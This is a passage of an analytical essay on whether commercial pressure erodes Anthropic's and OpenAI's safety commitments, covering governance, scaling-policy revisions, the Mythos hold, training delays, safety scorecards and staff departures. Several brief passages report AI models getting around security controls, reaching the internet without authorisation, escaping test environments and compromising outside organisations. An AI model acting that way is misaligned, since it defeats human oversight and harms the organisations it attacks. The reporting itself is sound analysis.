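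A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have made a hostile bid of this kind almost impossible. The note argues that profit can still erode their missions, because an AI company depends on people a charter cannot control, especially its investors and its most skilled staff. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, had reached a similar view soon after Altman's return. He argued that even inventive structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, and that independence from shareholders does not make directors socially responsible.

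Investors' pressure on OpenAI changed who receives the profits more than it changed who holds the formal power. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the limit with ordinary shares. The Japanese investor SoftBank had no seat on the board, but OpenAI needed its money, and SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring did not happen in time. The non-profit kept its control over the choice of directors, largely because two state officials insisted.

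Anthropic is less exposed to a single investor's demands, at least for now. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash before the share sale. He puts its adjusted operating margin at 11% of third-quarter revenue, which implies running costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. At that rate the cash would last more than two years with no revenue, and a company that delayed a new model would still be selling its old ones. But Anthropic's computing commitments are about six times its cash. It could defy its investors for several months, but over several years it would need money from them or its customers to meet those commitments.

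### What founder control protects

Supporters of Anthropic's structure answer these arguments by pointing to the founders' votes. They argue that Amodei and his colleagues started the company because they were worried about AI, so the way to protect the mission is to keep them in charge. A hedge fund with 2% of Etsy's shares could campaign to sell the whole company. A fund with the same stake in Anthropic could complain, but the founders could vote down any resolution it proposed and re-elect every director the trust does not choose.

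Founder control is common, however, among companies with no special mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have slightly lagged. Investors may accept founder control at the companies they most want to own. Founders who want to keep power for its own sake choose the same arrangement as founders who want to protect humanity, so outsiders can learn little from it about a founder's motives.

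The more serious problem is that the Class F share protects the founders' judgement even if that judgement changes. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of Facebook's votes in 2019, when he asked governments to regulate the internet, and still held one in 2025, when he promised to work with President Trump against foreign regulators. No shareholder could have forced him to change his mind. Google's founders also kept voting control when the company listed, so that it could ignore short-term pressure. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2025 it withdrew the promise while the founders still had that control. Both companies may have had respectable reasons for changing their positions, but secure control did not prevent the changes.

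Anthropic's arrangement is safer than Facebook's in one way, because seven people share the vote and most of them have to agree. But their judgments are hardly independent, since two are brother and sister and all seven left OpenAI together, for similar reasons, to build the same company. If one of them has misjudged how dangerous their models are, or how much worse the world would be if a rival led, the others may well have made the same mistake.

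The structure therefore protects a pause much better when the founders support it. If they wanted to hold back a model and investors objected, the Class F share would let the founders prevail, the trust would probably support them, and the pause would last as long as the company had the money and staff to sustain it. If the trust wanted to hold back a model and the founders objected, the founders could appeal to the employees and try to overrule the trust. If the founders were divided, their share would follow the public's vote on any question that went to shareholders, so investors would have the most influence just when some of the founders had begun to doubt the company's course.

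Anthropic has planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An outsider who bought up the Class A shares would then need several annual elections to replace even the directors the trust does not choose. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

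That could be decades away, since the founders are mostly in their thirties and forties and only three of them have to stay. But they expect AI to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe within a few years. If they are right, the company will face its most dangerous decisions while the founders can still overrule the trust with their employees' help.

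## What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and what they did

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's promises with its later conduct, even though they cannot watch its founders decide whether to hold back a model. They can do the same for OpenAI, whose record goes back further. They learn most from whether a company keeps a promise once doing so requires a real sacrifice, so it matters what the company had to give up to keep each promise and whether it was ahead of its rivals or behind them at the time.

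### Early promises

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI had no product to give up in 2018, but keeping the promise in 2026 could mean abandoning a business that it hopes to value at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and its leaders can put it off indefinitely by deciding that no rival shares their values.

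Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it released Claude in March 2023, it explained that it seldom published capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic probably lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot by waiting. But hardly anyone in 2022 expected chatbots to become so popular, so the founders may not have known how much they were giving up.

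A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some AI safety researchers accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier, while many employees denied that it had made one. The public statement was mainly about publishing research, so it does not settle the dispute. In any case, the aim did not last. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

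In July 2023, when OpenAI led the market on every measure, it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", spread over four years. If the company's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised fifth. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both its leaders resigned. It published no figures at the time showing how much computing power went to safety work elsewhere in the company.

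### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was a small company well behind OpenAI. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

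The policy always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the company's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act.

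Other changes were smaller. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard, ASL-3, did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the particular risks that the standard addressed. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard only eight days before it began applying it to a new model.

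OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it still led in revenue and market value. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had widened its own exception six months earlier, while it trailed OpenAI.

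### What replaced it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are fairly modest, and include keeping the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The industry recommendations include security good enough to protect models from most state-backed hackers, which Anthropic no longer promises to achieve alone. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

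Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to the new policy sets out these competitor-contingent commitments, which depend on what rivals are known to be doing. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

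| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
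| A rival with weaker safeguards is close behind | No specific promise; since April 2026, a statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

The last case is the most likely one, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out.

Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause with a promise to disclose more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

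### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has defended it. He reported that Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger levels within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He thought a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. The old rules also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was still below a threshold, because admitting that it had crossed the threshold would have had such serious consequences for the company.

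Karnofsky thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, a goal that needed cooperation from many busy teams. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, and he wishes the original had not given so strong an impression of a one-sided commitment.

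Many people had taken the policy as a binding promise. Some critics recall employees assuring them that Anthropic would keep to it even when that became painful, and Mowshowitz writes that people relied on the promise when they made important decisions. He calls version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its argument for safety is strong and can rewrite the policy at any time. The board must approve a rewrite after consulting the trust, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish it before the day it takes effect.

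Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper while relying on the exception, or openly dropped it. They think openly dropping it was the most honest choice, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Their argument supports the new policy better than it answers the charge of a broken promise, because a company can break its word for good reasons and still have broken it. The exception does not excuse Anthropic, because the company never invoked it. Invoking it would have required Anthropic to name a danger from a rival and press the government to respond, while rewriting the policy required neither. Outsiders should therefore treat Anthropic's later safety policies as forecasts of what it intends to do, and give much more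 weight to what it does.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance had to see the complete reports. Anthropic then reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, in a company of more than 5,000, saying that some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely.

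Anthropic also changed the definition of "highly capable" twice. Under the July version, a model can qualify if overall AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If a normal year's work is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed equals an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous year, largely with AI's help. This comes close to the policy's description, but METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities in general. The policy also compares the rate with progress made without significant help from AI, rather than with the previous year. Anthropic decides whether these differences matter, and therefore whether the strictest parts of its policy apply.

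The roadmap also covered data retention. Some business customers can choose zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record of what they do with its models. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to catch someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic reported in its log of policy updates in April that it had completed an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. Changing these rules would test Anthropic's priorities, because it would annoy the large customers who pay the most.

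### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic stood by a different principle and lost government business for it. It had held a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after version 3.0 took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would also stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

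Anthropic was still behind OpenAI in revenue and market value at the time. It sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order. But the company's revenue grew faster than ever, and the dispute made it much better known.

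The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose money for some principles. Although it turned out well, they could reasonably expect a large loss when they decided, because a ban threatened billions in sales. The refusal is weaker evidence about pacing, because refusing two uses of a model does not slow the development of the next one.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos is closer to the kind of restraint that the company was founded to practise. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few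 partners that defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that holding the models back "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If no other model had come close sooner, Anthropic's lead in that skill lasted about eight months, and it gave up roughly half of that lead by keeping Mythos from most customers for the first four. American rivals may well have caught up earlier, in which case Anthropic gave up a larger share.

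Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger for publicity. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The danger was therefore not invented, but Anthropic may also have had other reasons to wait, since a very large model is expensive to run and the company was short of computing power.

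Anthropic's written policy did not require this restraint. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer mentions cyberattacks, which the old policy had kept under assessment without making them a formal category. Within weeks, Anthropic was holding back its best model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company became more cautious in practice at almost the same time as it loosened its written commitments, so anyone who judged it by its policy alone would have missed its most expensive act of caution.

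Amodei's list also includes turning away Chinese-controlled companies and accepting strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Claude. These choices do hurt Anthropic's business, but a company that picks its own examples will leave out the cases where it chose revenue instead.

### Opening the company to outsiders

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, when it was roughly level with OpenAI. Amodei says the company has since begun working with them and notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The direct cost is small compared with that of delaying a model. The larger risk is that outsiders will publish something embarrassing, and METR's review shows this risk is real. Its finding that Anthropic's development had sped up so much appeared in the same month as the share sale and gave critics evidence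 for their claim that the company is driving the race.

A company with something to hide risks more by granting such access, so granting it is some evidence that Anthropic does not. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the evaluators can publish without permission and whether Anthropic can end their access. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to keep the job has some of the same incentives as a rating agency that the borrower pays.

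### The steps of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the delay in training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation, which was that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models. The 2023 policy would have demanded something very similar, a pause because the safeguards were not ready. But that policy described its standards in advance, so outsiders could have argued about whether the company had met them. In November, Anthropic set the standard itself, and it will judge in January whether it has met that standard.

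Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current products are unaffected, so any loss of sales will come later, when the next model arrives late. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for safety work when it matters most. By that estimate, Anthropic could lose first place because of the delay. The real loss may be smaller, since engineers can use the time to plan a more efficient training run.

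Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to the dozens of technical employees it had already shifted there indefinitely, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A hundred people are only about 2% of the company, but they come from the teams that build new models, where experienced researchers are hard to replace. If the moves last, they may set Anthropic back more than any of the other November steps, because a delay ends after a few weeks while the lost research continues to add up.

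The third step is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that AI might be six generations of Claude from a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, and the true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. This is a slight safety measure, but it has some value as a trial, since Anthropic will learn how to enforce such a rule inside a company before anyone has to write it into law.

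Lotz reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company that stops after a failure is partly protecting itself, so Anthropic's delay, which by Amodei's account followed no such failure, is somewhat better evidence of caution. Anthropic also had less to lose by delaying because OpenAI, its main rival, had recently lost time too.

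### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45. *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등* (김, 2026), a report from the Korean outlet Newsway, attributes the rise to the safety plan and suggests that investors now judge AI companies on trust as well as performance. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes it mostly to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in cryptography.

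The timing suggests that the rumours explain more of the rise in the shares than Amodei's essay does. The shares rose about 36% over five days, from roughly $79 to $107. Nearly half of that rise, to $91.88, came before Amodei published the essay, when no one outside the company knew of the delay. Nolan reports that the shares gained about 7% at the opening on the day of the essay, soon after it appeared. The rest of the rise came later, as Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. The essay can hardly explain more than the opening gain, and the weekend's rumours probably account for part of that.

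Investors could also have welcomed the delay for reasons unrelated to safety. It postpones a very expensive training run and may reduce the chance of harsher regulation. Some may have taken it as a hint that the next model is extremely powerful. Whatever their reasons, a rising share price makes restraint easier to repeat but less convincing as a sacrifice. If the shares had fallen and the company had then extended the delay, that would have revealed more about its priorities.

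### Outside scorecards

Several groups grade AI companies on safety, which is a check on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies from A to F. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the panel used 35 indicators drawn from public documents and a survey of the companies.

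| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |

Anthropic came first both times, but no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control. The French non-profit SaferAI rated Anthropic's risk management at 35% and OpenAI's at 33% in 2025. In October 2024, it had lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because the company's revised scaling policy replaced precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions.

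In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors graded 16 companies on their voluntary promises to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also score zero, so these security scores measure disclosure as much as safety.

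All these scores predate the events of 2026, and most of them measure what companies publish, so Anthropic could lose marks for version 3.0 and gain few for holding back Mythos. The scorecards are better for comparing companies in a given year than for showing whether success has changed one of them. They suggest that before Anthropic led the market, it was a little ahead of OpenAI, though both were far from the graders' standard.

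### What two companies can show

The next table sets the main steps beside each company's position when it took them.

| Date | Step | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises computing power for safety, then apparently fails to deliver | Ahead on every measure |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards are not ready | Well behind |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for careless rivals | Behind in revenue and value |
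| April 2025 | OpenAI adopts a similar exception | Ahead in revenue and value |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause, and refuses the Pentagon's terms | Behind in revenue and value; by its own account, months ahead in capability |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos | The same in February, overtaking OpenAI in value by July |
| September 2026 | OpenAI delays training after a security failure | Roughly level with Anthropic |
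| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training and moves staff | Roughly level in capability, newly listed |

Anthropic weakened its written policy while it still trailed OpenAI commercially, and showed its most expensive restraint once it was drawing level or ahead. That is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if commercial success simply corrupted safety-focused developers. OpenAI's record fits that explanation better, since it neglected one promise and qualified another while it was the clear leader. With only two companies and a handful of decisions, neither pattern proves much.

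A promise to pause at some future level of danger doesn't constrain a company until its models approach that level. AI progressed much faster than most people expected in 2023, so these promises became immediate constraints. That alone could explain why both companies loosened their policies, whichever was leading. Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 rests largely on how soon Anthropic might reach the level at which it had promised to pause.

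Politics changed too. In 2023 the White House was collecting safety promises from AI companies, and voluntary policies seemed likely to become the basis for law. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that lawmakers in California, New York and Europe built on them, which is some of the best evidence for the race to the top. But President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and Karnofsky came to think that strong regulation was unlikely. By November 2026 pressure for regulation had grown again, after AI systems evaded controls in several incidents and an election strengthened supporters of regulation. Anthropic's latest restraint may therefore be partly a response to rules it expects, as DuPont's was in 1986.

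The promises the companies dropped were more open-ended than the sacrifices they made. The promise to pause had no time limit, since the safeguards might have taken years. The hold on Mythos lasted four months, the training delay has lasted six weeks so far, and the waiting period is 14 days. Both companies seem willing to accept losses they can estimate, but much less willing to risk their place at the frontier. A long extension of the training delay while OpenAI trains its next model would be the first real exception.

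## What employees say about pressure and motives inside

People who have worked at Anthropic have described why it is so reluctant to risk its place at the frontier, and some resigned partly because of that reluctance. Each saw only part of the company, so the weight their accounts deserve depends on what job they did, when they left and what they stood to gain or lose by speaking.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

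Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to operate computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for researchers. He quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He set out his reasons that November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), after three months of talking with journalists, safety researchers and staff at other AI companies.

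He thinks Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he argues that people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. He gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

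Zarkesh sees the same reasoning in the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks competition also weakened Anthropic's safety policies, including the promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026. He also cites zero data retention for business customers, which Anthropic decided to end but then kept.

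The letter's most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. It justifies advancing the frontier largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust others to lead, and thinking better of OpenAI would weaken that justification. In the earlier worked example, this gives Anthropic a reason to overestimate how much more dangerous the world would be with a rival in front. Zarkesh says the same incentive affects individuals, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he did not fully see how this had shaped his own reasoning until he left.

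He therefore finds Anthropic's overall effect on the world hard to defend. He thinks it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers better models to imitate, and pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement. He also thinks its hawkish view of China and its competitors has made cooperation harder.

Zarkesh expects this distrust to do the most damage when companies negotiate over how to slow down. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which AI companies normally guard closely. He calls this "a true olive branch", though he accepts that a limit based on these figures might suit OpenAI and would only roughly reflect how dangerous a model is. Every possible limit has similar flaws, so Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to any limit that threatened its lead, and might not know whether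 it was refusing because of the objection or to protect its lead.

He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work with politicians and the precedents it has set for transparency. In the letter, which he updated the day after Amodei announced the training delay, he calls the delay, the embedded evaluators and the transfer of researchers to safety work "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". These steps count somewhat against his claim about the high bar, although Anthropic took them after he had left.

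A belief can be true even when people have a motive to hold it, and OpenAI may be the more dangerous company. By July 2026 its AI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Newton (2026) points out in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and compromised at least three outside organisations. Zarkesh could hear how colleagues argued in his job, but he probably learned less about why senior leaders made their decisions. He may also have replaced some of Anthropic's biases with those of the people at rival companies he spent months talking to.

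### Others who left

Jacob Coxon did pre-training research for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that neither was "acting responsibly". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. His post had 159 million views when Newton wrote about it. More senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), so the post's reach is weak evidence of how much Coxon knew.

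Coxon's interview the next day was more measured. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. This supports Zarkesh's account of distrust, which came more than two months later from a different part of the company.

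Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left two months short of that and gave up his stock, which is evidence that he was sincere. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to Anthropic, but his post attacked both companies.

Mrinank Sharma had been at Anthropic much longer, since 2023, and led its Safeguards Research Team. He resigned in February 2026, the same month the company dropped its promise to pause. Meyer's *Mission as Management* quotes his farewell letter as saying that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma was well placed to see such pressure, but Landymore complains in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter lacked specifics. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he meant the policy rewrite, a particular model or the ordinary strain of a demanding job. Sharma later wrote in *Why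 I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected the letter to attract so much attention and had only wanted to say an honest goodbye.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the best evidence about the early company, covering October 2022 to May 2023. Ivan Vendrov was a junior employee when Anthropic had about forty staff, and he reconstructs conversations from memory. He had hoped to help decide how AI could do the most good, but found the company pursuing dull uses such as automated customer support to earn revenue, which would attract investment to pay for bigger models. He also remembers that leaders responded well to criticism and that he could never refute the arguments for the strategy. Anthropic was then far behind OpenAI, so market leadership cannot have created this commercial pressure, though it may have increased it since.

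### Staff who stayed

Some current employees agree with much of what the critics say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed Coxon's claim that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thinks Anthropic "is trying its best", but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. He gave similar warnings in 2022 and has not softened them as Anthropic has grown richer. Huamani (2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Many companies preparing a share sale would have tried to stop them.

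Other people concerned about safety have joined. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. Other employees may also clear what they write with their employer, which is a reason to be cautious in interpreting both their praise and their silence.

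Amodei gives the fullest defence from inside. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Calvin had criticised Anthropic for commenting, after a White House accord on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this and two other episodes better. Amodei's reply confirms Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic treats staying in front as part of its mission, but not the claim that this belief distorts the company's judgement of its rivals.

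### New recruits

Vendrov recalls a lunch at which somebody said that everyone was at the company because they were worried about human extinction. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was "really cool". After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The company had about forty people at the time, and now that it has more than 5,000, its employees certainly have mixed motives.

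The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that median employee tenure is roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff at the time of the listing had arrived since mid-February 2026, and nearly all of them had worked there only while the company had no promise to pause. The true median may be even lower, because Fortune gave a headcount of 2,500 when Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing. Unless that number was already out of date, the workforce had doubled within months.

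Amodei says he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that he leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". This communication may help thousands of newcomers take the dangers of AI seriously, but it could also spread the founders' view of OpenAI and China to people who have never worked anywhere else in the industry.

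### Shares and the founders' pledge

Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the listing made hundreds of employees millionaires and that Amodei wants new recruits to care about more than money. Fore (2026) had reported in August that the expected windfall appeared to worry the company's leaders, who had added a question about it to job interviews.

How much an employee gained depended heavily on when they joined. Suppose Anthropic granted someone $500,000 of shares in February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion. At the listing's offer price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth almost $2 million, ignoring any new shares issued in between. A $500,000 grant made later, at a valuation of $965 billion, would be worth about $780,000. If a long delay lowered the share price, both employees would lose money,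 but the earlier recruit would lose two and a half times as much.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking him in 2022 to pledge two-thirds of his shares, as the founders had done. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer, and he agreed.

Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $25 billion at the end of November 2026. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of that would leave each with about $5 billion, which is strong evidence that they don't want the money mainly for themselves. But the pledge doesn't make them indifferent to the share price. If the price rises by $10, each founder's holding gains $2.4 billion, of which $480 million is for the founder and $1.92 billion is for charity. A founder who cares about the charities has as much reason as before to want the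 price to rise.

The pledge could make a founder care more about the share price. A founder with $5 billion has little use for another dollar and might value it at 10 cents, but value a dollar for malaria treatment or AI safety research at a full dollar. With 80% going to charity, each dollar gained is worth 82 cents to the founder (2 cents for the part they keep and 80 cents for the rest), compared with 10 cents if they kept everything. The founder now wants growth more, mostly for reasons other than greed, and has a moral justification for wanting it.

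Anthropic's gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund has a similar effect, because the fund will have more to spend if the company is worth more. Many employees also plan to donate shares, and some will probably give to AI safety groups that are supposed to scrutinise Anthropic. Donors would have less interest in the share price if they sold early and gave away the cash instead of promising to give later.

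### Departures from OpenAI

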